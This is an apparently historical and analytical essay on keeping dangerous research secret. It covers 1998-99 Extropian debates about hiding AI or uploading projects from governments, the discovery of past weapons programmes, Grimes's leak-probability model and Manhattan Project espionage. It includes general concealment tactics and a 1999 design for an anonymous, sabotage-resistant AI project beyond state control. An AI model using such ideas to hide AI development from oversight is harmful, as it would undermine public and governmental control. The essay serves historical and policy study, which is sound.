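# Can Dangerous Research Be Kept Secure? Secrecy, Espionage and Sabotage in Weapons, AI and Brain Emulation Projects

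## What would a secure research project have to withstand?

Research security means protecting a research project from people who want to find, copy or stop it. Governments have practised it most intensively around nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now face many of the same problems. Security matters more when the technology is dangerous, because whoever steals the work could use it to do harm, and any government that hears of the work has a reason to take it over.

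In 1998 and 1999, enthusiasts for future technology on the Extropians email list argued about who would control AI, or a method for copying human minds into computers, and whether a private group could develop either one out of a government's reach. Two of their claims were concrete enough to check: that a laboratory for copying minds is too big to hide, and that programmers could build an AI from home over encrypted links. Checking them requires a careful definition of "secure".

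### Three goals

Concealment means keeping outsiders from learning that a project exists, or its size and purpose. Confidentiality means keeping its designs, code, data and results from outsiders. Resistance to interference means the work continues even when someone tries to sabotage it, seize it or threaten the people who do it.

A project can manage one of these and fail at another. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, hid its purpose from the American public until August 1945, even as Soviet agents inside it leaked designs. When a company sells access to a chatbot and keeps the underlying model on its own servers, everybody knows about the project but outsiders cannot copy the model. Open-source software has neither concealment nor confidentiality, because its authors publish every line. But it is very hard to stop, because people around the world hold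 complete copies that would survive a raid on any one author's home.

In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal scholar Pozen (2010) distinguishes deep government secrets from shallow ones, a distinction close to that between concealment and confidentiality. A secret is deep when a small group of similarly placed officials hides even the fact that it is hiding something. It is shallow when the public knows that officials are withholding a particular item but does not know its contents. Most secrets fall somewhere between, depending on how many people know of them, what sorts of people, how much they know and how soon they find out. Timing matters a good deal for research, because a project that needs four years to finish does not have to stay hidden for decades.

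### The adversaries

Foreign states have the most patience and the largest budgets. They may want to copy the work, learn how far it has got, or stop it. Stopping it conflicts with the other two aims, because a spy benefits as long as the project continues.

A project's own government can send inspectors, classify the results, pass a law or confiscate the equipment, all without having to break in. A state weapons programme has little to fear from this adversary, but it may be the most important one for a private group working on something with military uses.

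Criminals want money, so they look for whatever they can sell or hold to ransom, and they usually don't care what the research is for. Violent opponents of a technology want the work to end and gain nothing from a copy of it.

Insiders, people with legitimate access, can work for any of these adversaries or only for themselves. They may leak out of conviction, steal for pay or sabotage out of a grudge. The Extropians also worried that an insider might want to use the technology personally before anyone else could, a motive that is rare in ordinary espionage.

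### What there is to take

A trained AI model consists of a list of numbers, called the model weights, stored in files. Anyone who copies the files can run the model on suitable machines without repeating the work that produced the weights. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make a system better or cheaper to train. Some are short enough to explain in one conversation, and employees who change jobs still remember them. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to produce the weights and, loosely, the chips that perform it. Nobody can copy chips over a network, but they take up buildings and draw electricity, so outsiders may notice them, and a government can seize them.

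Uploading, or whole brain emulation, means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working model of it on a computer. Nobody can yet do this for a human. The Extropians judged the scale of the task partly from Ralph Merkle's 1989 Xerox paper, *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures*. By then, researchers had reconstructed pieces of nervous tissue containing up to a few hundred neurons. The most complete case was a nematode worm with 338 cells in its nervous system, and people had to analyse the images by eye. Merkle still thought that better microscopes, stains and image-reading software would make a complete map of the connections in a human brain possible within a few decades.

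A map of the brain's connections is still some way short of a running mind. *The race between Nanotechnology and AI*, a mailing-list post from July 1999, gave two physical routes to an upload. One was to turn the brain into a glass-like solid with little damage, then scan it in a way that destroys it. The other was to put between a million and a billion tiny machines inside a living skull and convert the brain gradually. Both routes need a patient or a body, and specialised apparatus, but the finished upload would be a file as easy to copy as a set of model weights.

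### The exchange of 1998 and 1999

*A double feature on the extropians* describes the Extropians as techno-optimist libertarians who hoped to improve on human nature by technical means. *The Politics of Transhumanism* dates the founding of their email list to 1991. The Awl's *The Origin of Tech Species* lists cryptography, anonymous digital cash, AI, mind-uploading and how bad the government was among the list's favourite subjects. People with those interests were likely to see the state as the adversary and encryption as the remedy, and most Extropians did.

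A member who signed as den Otter had written that the rich and powerful would get uploading first. At the end of October 1998, Randall Randall (1998) doubted this in *Re: Transhumanity and "inhumanity"*, because such people spend little time in laboratories, while the scientists who build a technology are right next to it. Den Otter (1998) replied in the same thread that funders employ security men to watch the scientists. He said the government had let the makers of the first atomic bomb handle it only under strict supervision, and he expected the same for uploading and AI.

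Randall did not think the comparison held. Security staff who can tell whether a scientist is cheating must understand the technology, so hiring them adds another layer of insiders between the owner and the technology. Randall also argued that an engineer could never have built further bombs in secret, because "A-bombs do not manufacture more." The second argument is stronger. An engineer who left the bomb programme knowing everything about the design still had no plutonium, so a government could control the weapon by guarding the material. An upload or an AI program has no such bottleneck if ordinary computers can run it, because a thief needs only one copy.

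Den Otter replied to the point about guards by describing what security officers call compartmentalisation, in which most employees know only their own specialty and have at most a vague idea of the end product. But he conceded most of Randall's case, because some small group must have full access and understand what it has, and he thought it fairly trivial which of them would use the technology first. The following March another member, Michael Lorrey, suggested screening candidates for uploading with lie detectors and an oath of office. Den Otter (1999) replied in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* that this would catch the bad liars and the openly unstable but miss the dangerous ones, who could trick the machine or bribe the investigators.

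In the summer of 1999, Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 19 and later well known for his warnings about AI, wanted AI to be developed before uploading. He expected AI around 2020 and uploading around 2040. Den Otter wanted uploading first, and remarked that stopping Yudkowsky would not be hard. In *Re: IA vs. AI was: longevity vs singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) agreed that one bullet would do it, but said this would delay AI by only a few years. When den Otter added that "Luddites" might discover AI and do serious damage, Yudkowsky answered that they would damage uploading more: "It's a lot harder to run an uploading project using PGP." PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) encrypts messages so that only the intended recipient can read them.

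When Den Otter asked why encryption should favour AI, Yudkowsky (1999) replied in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)* by comparing the equipment each project needs. One could "at least try" to run an AI on a network of home computers with secure connections. Surgery to raise human intelligence, he wrote, needs a complete hospital, brain scanners and a laboratory able to adapt devices made for epilepsy. Uploading needs either a huge laboratory or nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things molecule by molecule, and "You can't hide the lab".

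Yudkowsky had little evidence that an uploading laboratory would have to be enormous. He had cited Merkle's paper for an estimate that uploading one person would take a Manhattan Project and arrive in 2040, but den Otter found no such estimate in it. Merkle had written that about a billion dollars, special-purpose hardware and the technology of ten or twenty years later would be enough to determine the brain's structure. Yudkowsky checked the paper and agreed that the estimate wasn't there, and he could not find the source he remembered. He now read the paper as a plan to make a wiring diagram from brain slices over three years, which he thought would preserve neither sentience nor basic function. His claim about the laboratory's size therefore rested on a general sense of the difficulty. It may well be true, but nobody on the list had estimated what such a laboratory would cost.

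### A project that does not mind spies

Meanwhile another member, Jeff Davis (1999), had argued in *Re: IA vs. AI (vs. humanity)* that the military potential of AI and of enhanced human intelligence would guarantee government monitoring, and that fear of a rival getting there first would compel the United States to stay ahead. J. R. Molloy predicted that anyone who came too close to real AI would go missing. Davis asked how to avoid this outcome, and Yudkowsky suggested in one line that the programmers run an open-source project and communicate through anonymous PGP.

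Davis liked the idea but doubted that the group could carry it out covertly without slip-ups. The authorities would not let private citizens build a nuclear bomb or a lethal virus, and Davis thought they would be unlikely to allow this either.

Yudkowsky argued that the project should be built to withstand slips, and even FBI agents posing as members. Every participant would be anonymous, and each would keep a full copy of the project on their own hard drive and synchronise it independently. The code would be modular, check itself and keep working when some of its components had been sabotaged. The AI would run across many machines, on the assumption that neither the communications nor the software modules could be trusted.

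Of the three goals, this design gives up confidentiality altogether, because anyone who joins, including an FBI agent or a foreign spy, receives a complete copy of the work. In exchange, the project is harder to disrupt, since there is no office to raid and no single person whose arrest would end it. Encryption hides who the participants are but not what they are making. Anyone who thinks the content itself is dangerous will find this design a bad choice, but in 1999 Yudkowsky did not think it was dangerous. He expected a badly motivated AI to be fairly hard to turn into a serious threat.

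List members also thought secrecy was expensive. John Clark claimed that putting a project into deep secrecy raises its costs and slows it by about 30%, though he gave no source for the figure. In *IA projects (was IA vs. AI)*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that experiments in enhancing human intelligence would be so illegal that they would have to run abroad or in hiding, which "would add considerably to costs". He also objected that an AI project run in secret escapes public supervision and error correction.

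Yudkowsky thought that if Zyvex, a nanotechnology company then trying to build molecular machines, succeeded, the US government would confiscate everything. The alternative was for the company to stay secret until it could fight the government and win, which he called fairly unlikely because it would have to develop every application alone. After confiscation, the United States might conquer the world with the technology or try to keep it secret, and if the secret got out, somebody might launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. A few days earlier, he had argued that nuclear arsenals had left time to react because they take years and great resources to build, other countries can see them coming, and they do not replicate. He thought one person in a laboratory could go from nothing to a full nanotechnological arsenal in hours.

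### What the argument takes for granted

Yudkowsky's case for AI depends on AI needing little visible equipment. He said this most plainly in September 1999, when he wrote that all you need to speed up AI is "a desktop computer, a compiler, and an excellent mind." But that describes what one contributor needs, and his other posts point to a much larger total. In August he had written that the last programs before a self-improving AI would probably be too expensive for anyone to run several experiments. In October, *>H: The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999) gave a hoped-for timeline in which his institute tested an AI on spare computing donated by the whole planet for one day, with a press release that hid its purpose in jargon. Everyone would have known about the test, but hardly anyone would have known what it was for. Paul Hughes likewise argued that a clever enough protocol for using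 the internet's computers would always beat any government's central capacity, though he noted that the government could use the same method. These posts require scattered equipment, which is not the same as requiring little equipment. Scattering works only if the calculation splits into pieces that home machines can handle over slow connections, a point engineers have since tested.

The plan also assumes that encryption protects a collaboration. PGP encrypts the text of a message, but it does not by itself hide who is writing to whom, or stop a member from reporting what he has legitimately read. Every participant would have to stay anonymous through years of joint work, which is the difficulty Davis had in mind. Yudkowsky moved away from the open part of the scheme fairly soon. On 1 January 2000 he announced a plan for reaching AI through open-source development, but according to a note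 later added to *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), the institute founded that July did not currently plan to work that way. Years later, in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he guessed that if he had a government of his own, its obvious course on AI would be "a Manhattan Project on an island somewhere".

Finally, Davis, Molloy and Yudkowsky all supposed that a government that sees a powerful technology coming will seize it. Apart from den Otter's example of the atomic bomb, they offered no cases, and their own experience suggested otherwise. Yudkowsky was publishing his intentions under his own name, and he complained that no intelligence agency had contacted him. He supposed that the agencies either did not know or did not care. Davis answered that they knew and cared but did not need him yet. If Davis was right,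 a government will step in only if officials both see the project and believe it is about to work, so an open project with nothing to show may be left alone for a long time.

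## How long did past weapons programmes stay hidden?

Officials can act on a project only if they know about it. Weapons programmes give the longest record of how quickly officials discover secret projects, because rival governments have spent so much looking for them. The table covers eight programmes. Starting dates are approximate, and "firm evidence" means that a rival government (or, for the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, the police) had good reason to believe it knew what the work was for.

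| Programme | Size | Work began | Rival or police had firm evidence | Public found out | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (United States) | 125,000 people at peak, $2 billion | 1942 | Soviet Union by about 1942, Germany in August 1945 | August 1945 | Spies, missing physics papers |
| Dimona reactor (Israel) | A few thousand people | 1958 | 1960 | December 1960 | Aerial photographs, diplomats' reports |
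| Biopreparat (Soviet Union) | 30,000 people or more | 1973 | 1989 | Early 1990s | A defector |
| Uranium enrichment (Iraq) | Several thousand people | About 1982 | 1991 | 1991 | A defector, uranium traces, inspections after a lost war |
| Natanz enrichment plant (Iran) | Room for about 50,000 centrifuges | About 2000 | By 2002 | August 2002 | Construction, an exile group's announcement |
| Fordow enrichment plant (Iran) | Room for about 3,000 centrifuges | About 2006 | By 2009 | September 2009 | Tunnelling, intelligence sources |
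| Al Kibar reactor (Syria) | One reactor | About 2001 | 2007 | 2007 to 2008 | Photographs from inside the building |
| Aum Shinrikyo's weapons work (Japan) | A small group within a sect of over 10,000 | 1990 | Late 1994 | 1995 | Fumes, deaths, sarin residue in soil |

A programme's size is a poor guide to how long it stayed hidden. The Soviet Union hid the scale of Biopreparat, which had tens of thousands of employees, for about sixteen years, while Iran hid the much smaller Fordow plant for about three. Who was looking and what they expected to see mattered more than size.

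### The Manhattan Project

The American bomb programme was very large for a secret project. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) uses a once-secret personnel report to show that employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, less than two years after the bomb had been a theory on paper. That figure leaves out most of the people involved, because turnover was high. Construction workers at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, left at an average rate of 20% a month. Allowing for turnover, Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people, or one American in 250, worked on the bomb before August 1945. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapon, employed at most a couple of thousand of them.

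Few of these people knew enough to give the secret away. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Spotlight*, only project officials and top scientists knew what the project was trying to make. Bill Wilcox, who worked at the Oak Ridge uranium site in Tennessee, asked at his job interview what he would be doing, and the interviewer told him only that it was secret. A carpenter who quit Hanford could tell his family about a vast plant in the desert, but he did not know what it produced.

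The government also had help from newspapers. Its Office of Censorship ran a largely voluntary code, and in June 1943 it asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or uranium, but some did. Speaking on the New York radio station WQXR, Wellerstein described several wartime press leaks, including one in March 1944 by John W. Raper of the Cleveland Press. Raper had come across Los Alamos on a trip to New Mexico and told his readers about a mystery city run by a physicist named Oppenheimer. By the summer of 1945, many politicians and journalists in Washington knew that the army was working on some kind of atomic weapon.

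*WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014) draws on a then newly declassified volume of the project's official history. Army security officers investigated over 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorised people, about 100 of suspected espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. In 1943 agents investigated several Protestant clergymen in the South who had preached on the devastating energy in tiny amounts of uranium-235, and traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. The official history attributed the project's secrecy mainly to patriotism and loyalty to the troops, and less to fear of prosecution.

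The project still came as a shock when President Truman revealed it on 6 August 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima. Americans were astounded to learn of a secret operation with a plant, payroll and workforce comparable to those of the car industry, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Even people who had worked at the sites were surprised, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History notes in its account of wartime censorship.

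The project was never much of a secret in Moscow. Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium nuclei can split spontaneously, tried to catch up on foreign research while serving as an air force lieutenant. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he noticed that articles on uranium, which had appeared regularly before the war, were missing. He concluded that other countries had classified the work and were building a bomb. In 1941 and 1942 he wrote to fellow physicists, to the government's science chief Sergei Kaftanov and eventually to Stalin. He warned Stalin that when the West had a bomb, "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the work at home.

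Flyorov had correctly inferred that the research existed from the absence of published results. American physicists had begun withholding their results, partly at the urging of the physicist Leo Szilard, and this helped to reveal the research to anyone who knew what should have been published.

It is less certain how much his letter mattered. Kaftanov later recalled Flyorov's letters as an essential factor in the decision to start a Soviet programme. But the museum's profile *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the one addressed to him, and a Russian historian has written about distorted versions of the letters in print. Moscow also had better information. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview*, the historian David Holloway says that a British report on the feasibility of a bomb had reached Moscow through a spy in October 1941.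 Nobody acted on it, because the German army was approaching the city and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered work on uranium to begin in September 1942, after a report about German research arrived by another route. Flyorov's reasoning shows what a careful outsider could infer, but his letters probably did not start the Soviet bomb programme on their own.

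German physicists never drew the same conclusion from the same clues, so they knew almost nothing about the Allied bomb project while another rival knew a great deal. When interned German scientists heard the first BBC report about Hiroshima, Werner Heisenberg, the best known of them, thought some dilettante had misled the Allies. He and his colleagues had not worked out how little uranium a bomb would need, so they had little reason to think anyone would spend billions on one.

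### Buildings that outsiders could see

Israel began building a reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, in 1958 with French help. American U-2 spy planes photographed the site that same year, but intelligence agencies did not conclude that it was a secret reactor until late 1960. In the meantime, Israeli officials described the site to American diplomats as a textile plant and later as a centre for metallurgical research. A post-mortem in Washington found that the agencies could have recognised the reactor sooner from information they already had.

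Newspapers revealed Israel's reactor at Dimona in December 1960. David Ben-Gurion, the prime minister, acknowledged the reactor but told parliament it was for peaceful research. American experts visited almost every year from 1961 to 1969 without finding proof of weapons work. Their hosts controlled the length and route of the tours, and the experts did not see the underground plant for extracting plutonium. The public got its first detailed look in 1986, when Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician, gave photographs to the Sunday Times. The reactor had stayed secret from the public for less than three years, and the weapons work at the site for more than twenty-five.

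Weapons programmes can stay hidden because they share most of their visible equipment with legitimate projects. A reactor that makes plutonium for bombs can also make isotopes for hospitals. Power stations use uranium that has been slightly enriched, which means increasing the share of the isotope that splits easily, and bombs use uranium that has been highly enriched. The differences between the two kinds of project, such as how often the operators change a reactor's fuel, are usually hidden inside the building.

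Iraq benefited even more from this ambiguity. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year during the 1980s. They checked the material that Iraq had declared, while Iraqi scientists in other buildings there worked on enriching uranium. The scientists had chosen calutrons, which separate isotopes with large electromagnets. The United States had used calutrons in the Manhattan Project and then abandoned them as wasteful, so foreign analysts were not looking for them.

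Iraqi engineers also avoided the features that a photo analyst would check first. At Tarmiya, one of the main calutron sites, they did without a security fence because the plant already stood inside a large military zone. They brought in its electricity by underground cable from a substation several kilometres away.

When the Gulf War began in January 1991, the American target list included two Iraqi nuclear sites. Inspectors later identified more than twenty. They had unusual help, including a defector's description of the programme and traces of enriched uranium on the clothes of foreigners whom Iraq had held hostage at Tuwaitha. They also had rights of access that Iraq accepted only after losing the war. In June 1991 they photographed trucks carrying calutron parts away from a site while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air. It is hard to say how much longer the programme would have stayed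 hidden without the war.

Syria had North Korean help in building a reactor near the Euphrates. Its engineers hid the reactor's recognisable shape under a plain outer shell and ran the cooling pipes underground. American analysts had identified the building as suspicious by 2006 but couldn't tell what it was. Early in 2007 Israeli intelligence obtained photographs taken inside it, showing a reactor much like the one at Yongbyon in North Korea. Israel bombed the site that September, and the United States published its evidence the following April. Syria denied that the building had been a reactor, and the IAEA did not conclude until 2011 that it very likely was.

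Iran's enrichment plants were harder to disguise because Iran had to dig large holes for them. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group publicly announced that there was a plant at Natanz, which American intelligence already knew about. The announcement led inspectors to other sites, including a workshop in Tehran that was nominally a watch company. Iran refurbished the workshop before letting inspectors take samples, but the samples still contained particles of enriched uranium.

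Western intelligence agencies watched Iran tunnel into a mountain at Fordow, near Qom, for several years before the American, British and French leaders announced the plant in September 2009. The leaders argued that its size did not fit a peaceful programme, because about 3,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, were far too few to fuel a power station but could have produced enough material for a bomb in about a year. Iran replied that it wanted a backup in case somebody attacked its enrichment plant at Natanz. The number of machines fitted either explanation, so the leaders' case also relied on Iran's record of hiding such plants.

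### Accidents and defectors

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and built up its own programme soon afterwards. Part of the programme belonged to the military, and another part, Biopreparat, looked like a civilian network of pharmaceutical and biotechnology institutes. Many of Biopreparat's staff did ordinary research alongside the secret work. Bacteria for vaccines and for weapons can be grown in much the same tanks, so aerial photographs could do little to show which a factory was producing.

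In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The outbreak was one of the clearest signs a secret weapons programme could leave, but governments and scientists still disagreed about its cause. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly suspected a weapons accident from 1980, but several Western scientists found the meat explanation plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock and the KGB had removed the hospital records.

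Boris Yeltsin, who had been the regional party chief at the time, acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that was downwind of the laboratory on a single day, and animals had died in villages further along the same line. Tainted meat, the Soviet explanation, would not have produced this pattern. That explanation had been convincing enough that Meselson himself had earlier found it believable.

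Western governments learned the scale of Biopreparat from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes in Leningrad and defected to Britain in October 1989. He could explain what the equipment was for and how the supposedly civilian institutes were connected. When British and American inspectors toured four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, their hosts still denied any work on weapons. The inspectors saw far more capacity than the sites' stated purposes required, but found no weapon.

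Aum Shinrikyo was a religious sect with money and a few capable scientists but no state protection. Its members tried to make botulinum toxin in 1990, and in 1993 they sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo. Nobody fell ill, because the sect had used a harmless vaccine strain. Neighbours complained about the smell, and officials took samples without realising they contained anthrax.

Its chemical work went further, and in June 1994 members released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto, killing seven people and injuring an eighth who died years later. In July people living near the sect's compound by Mount Fuji complained of fumes, and in November soil from the area tested positive for sarin residue. A national newspaper reported the finding on 1 January 1995. Police were wary of moving against a registered religion, and they were still preparing a raid when members released sarin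 in the Tokyo subway on 20 March, killing 13 people about four months after the authorities obtained the soil evidence.

### Which traces recur

Photographs and traces in soil tended to show outsiders where to look, but construction and equipment left a project's purpose unclear. Pasechnik, Vanunu, the Iraqi defector and the Soviet spies in Britain and the United States all revealed that purpose. In Syria the decisive evidence was a set of photographs, but these also depended on a person, since someone had taken them inside the facility.

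Physical traces were most useful where the material was distinctive. Dust from an enrichment plant carries isotope ratios that do not occur in nature, and sarin breaks down into compounds with few innocent sources. Anthrax was much less informative at Sverdlovsk because sheep and cattle also get it. Purchases gave outsiders clues too, especially in Iran and Iraq, which bought specialised parts abroad, though most of these parts had other uses.

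Outsiders can also know that a project exists and what it is for, yet misjudge how far it has got. American officials knew after 1945 that the Soviet Union wanted a bomb. Holloway gives official figures showing that over 600,000 people were involved by 1951, many of them mining uranium. The CIA still thought the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb was 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the explosion a few days later. Such evidence comes too late for a government that hopes to intervene before a rival finishes.

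Expectations contributed to nearly all of these failures. Beria distrusted sound information because it looked too good to be true, and analysts ignored calutrons because they thought no one would choose them. A project may therefore stay hidden longer by using an unfashionable method than by tightening security, though its managers would have to know which methods their rivals consider unfashionable.

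### How fast should a large secret leak?

Many of these exposures came from insiders, which raises the question of how the risk grows with the number of people who know the secret. Grimes (2016) tried to estimate this in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. He wanted to show that popular conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing, would need so many participants that somebody would have talked.

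Grimes assumes that each participant has a small, constant chance p per year of giving the secret away, by accident or on purpose, and that one such leak is enough to expose it. If N people know the secret, the chance that at least one of them leaks in a given year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. He uses this as the rate of exposure, so that the chance L of exposure within t years is

L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

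This version holds when N stays the same. For a changing workforce, his original paper simply put the new value of N into the same formula, which was a mistake. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the product with a sum of the risk over time:

L = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ [1 − (1 − p)^N(s)] ds)

The two forms give identical results when N is constant. Grimes used the corrected form again in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.

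To estimate p, Grimes took three scandals that insiders had exposed and assumed that each had a 50% chance of being exposed by the time it was. Edward Snowden revealed the PRISM surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) after about six years, and Grimes counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff as knowing about it. This gives p = 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, or about four fatal leaks per million people per year. The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis, involved 6,700 people over 25 years and gives almost the same value. The third case, bad forensic science at the FBI, involved 500 people over six years and gives 2.45 × 10⁻⁴, about sixty times as high. Grimes used the lowest figure in order to favour the conspirators.

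With that figure, the formula gives these chances of exposure:

| Years | 1,000 people | 125,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 33% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 70% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 86% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 98% |

A thousand people could apparently keep a secret for 170 years before the chance of exposure reached one half, while for 125,000 people it would take less than two years. These results depend heavily on p, the yearly chance of exposure per person. With the FBI value, a thousand people have an 89% chance of exposure within ten years instead of 4%. One critic in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) called the input values "completely unsupportable", which is hard to dispute given such a wide range.

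Grimes's formula also treats the probability of at least one leak in a year as if it were a rate. Because a probability cannot exceed one, the formula never gives a chance of exposure above 63% in the first year, however many people are involved and however careless they are. For 125,000 people over three years, it gives 70%, whereas combining every person's chance of leaking directly gives 78%. This error is minor compared with the uncertainty in p.

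The choice of N makes a bigger difference. The Manhattan Project briefly had 125,000 employees, most of whom did not know the secret. If about a thousand did, the model gives a risk of about 1% over three years, compared with 70% if every employee counts. Compartmentalisation is meant to reduce the risk in this way. Grimes accepts that only people with adequate knowledge should count towards N, but he fitted p using the entire staff of agencies.

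Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects to this and to the idea that one leak is enough to expose a secret. Several people reported NSA surveillance before Snowden, including Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, in 2006. Little happened, because they could not prove as much as Snowden later did. The Tuskegee study is an odd example of a secret, because its researchers had published their work openly in medical journals. The wartime bomb project supports Hagen's objection even better than his own examples do, because its security officers investigated more than 1,500 leaks and the American public still did not find out. The parameter p would therefore have to be the chance of a leak that people notice and believe, which depends a good deal on the audience.

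Unlike the public, a foreign intelligence service can follow up a fragment of information by comparing it with aerial photographs and paying an insider for more, all without revealing what it has learned. Grimes says he leaves out detection by outsiders, so his figures do not estimate how long Dimona could have hidden from American aircraft, or the Manhattan Project from Soviet agents. For Biopreparat, his model gives an 84% chance of exposure, based on 30,000 people over sixteen years. This apparent success depends on applying a leak rate from Americans with free newspapers to Soviet citizens who risked execution.

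### The programmes nobody found

All three of Grimes's cases and all eight programmes in the first table are secrets that came out. Hagen, following the philosopher David Coady, notes that no one can give an example of a secret that people are still keeping, however many there are. Without data on programmes that stayed secret, we cannot work out what share of secret programmes are exposed.

Grimes concedes that relying on exposed cases might make his estimate of p too high, but says he deliberately overstated the number of people involved, which lowers the estimate. Both effects are real, but nobody knows how large either is, so there is no good reason to assume they cancel out.

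The record of past weapons programmes probably makes secrecy look harder than it is, because it leaves out any programme that is still hidden. Including those programmes would lengthen the average time to discovery. South Africa's programme came close to being one of them. The country built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about them in March 1993. Other governments had suspected a weapons programme since 1977, when a Soviet satellite photographed a test site in the Kalahari, but de Klerk's announcement confirmed that the bombs had existed. Without it, historians might still be arguing over whether South Africa ever finished one.

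Small programmes are the most likely to be missing from the record, because they leave fewer traces and often fail before they hurt anyone. Aum sprayed anthrax over Tokyo in 1993, but investigators learned this only because the subway attack later led to arrests and confessions, after which scientists tested stored samples and found the bacteria. If the sect had given up in 1993, the spraying would have been recorded only as a complaint about a bad smell.

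## What did spies take from past weapons programmes, and how much did it help?

Soviet intelligence knew about the Allied bomb project by 1942. Over the next few years its agents delivered about 10,000 pages of technical material, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, copied the American plutonium design. Historians still disagree about how much time the theft saved. Much of the disagreement is about how much a stolen design helps people who still have to build the weapon themselves.

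### The spies at Los Alamos

Klaus Fuchs had the best access. He was a German physicist and Communist who had fled to Britain from the Nazis, and he offered to spy for the Soviet Union in 1941 after joining British atomic research. According to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, he spent the first part of 1944 in New York working on gaseous diffusion, which enriches uranium by forcing it as a gas through porous barriers. In August he moved to the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos, where he stayed until June 1946.

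At Los Alamos, Fuchs helped develop implosion, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it goes off. He gave his courier written figures on diffusion and bomb design. He also told the Soviet physicists that plutonium atoms often split spontaneously, which rules out the simpler method of firing one piece of plutonium into another. David Holloway said in an interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that this was new to them, because they had no plutonium to test.

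Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, approached a Soviet representative in New York in late 1944. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a US Energy Department history, describes his reports on implosion as less detailed than Fuchs's but useful as confirmation. Neither man knew that the other was spying. Having two independent sources mattered a good deal to Soviet officials, who worried that the FBI might be feeding them a false design.

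David Greenglass was an army machinist who made moulds for the explosive charges around the bomb's core. He learned that he was working on an atomic bomb from his wife, who had heard it from Soviet agents. He supplied sketches, names of possible recruits and a piece of the triggering mechanism, but could not provide a formula describing the charges when a Soviet officer asked for one. Greenglass's courier later offered to visit him again while on a trip to see Fuchs, but the courier's Soviet superior told him not to bother.

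Historians publicly identified a fourth Los Alamos spy, the electrical technician Oscar Seborer, only in 2019. In *The fourth atomic spy*, Carr and McGehee (2021) note that he knew a lot about the bomb's firing circuit but had limited knowledge of the rest. They think Fuchs's information was almost certainly the most useful.

Money mattered little to most of these spies. Soviet officers pressed small sums on their agents, partly to be able to blackmail them later. Greenglass received a total of $850 before his handlers gave him $5,000 to flee. He later described himself as "young, stupid, and immature" but "a good Communist." Fuchs was also a Communist, and kept his friendships and his spying separate in his mind.

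Hall said in old age that he had wanted to prevent an American monopoly. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, is somewhat suspicious of this explanation, because a balance of power was an easier justification to give in 1997 than in 1944. But *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study funded by the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, quotes notes from Soviet archives that record Hall making a similar argument at the time. He told his contact that the Soviet Union should not have to face blackmail at a peace conference.

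### How the spies came to light

Security officers at Los Alamos opened letters and listened to telephone calls, but caught no spies there. The breakthrough came from encrypted Soviet telegrams, which the United States had been collecting since 1939. In February 1943, army codebreakers began a project, later called Venona, to read them. The National Security Agency's *Venona Story* (2019) explains what made it possible to read the messages.

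A Soviet clerk first looked up each word in a codebook and replaced it with a number. He then disguised that number by adding a random one from a printed sheet called a one-time pad. Nobody can break this system if each sheet is truly random and the clerks use it only once. But the Soviet pad makers apparently issued some sheets twice. If a clerk adds the same random number *k* to two code numbers *a* and *b*, an eavesdropper can subtract one result from the other:

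(a + k) − (b + k) = a − b

The random number cancels out. The difference does not immediately reveal either word, but analysts can look for patterns in it, and American codebreakers gradually reconstructed the codebook. Their success depended on how many sheets the pad makers had reused. They could read 49% of the 1944 messages from the KGB's New York office to Moscow but only 1.8% of those from 1942.

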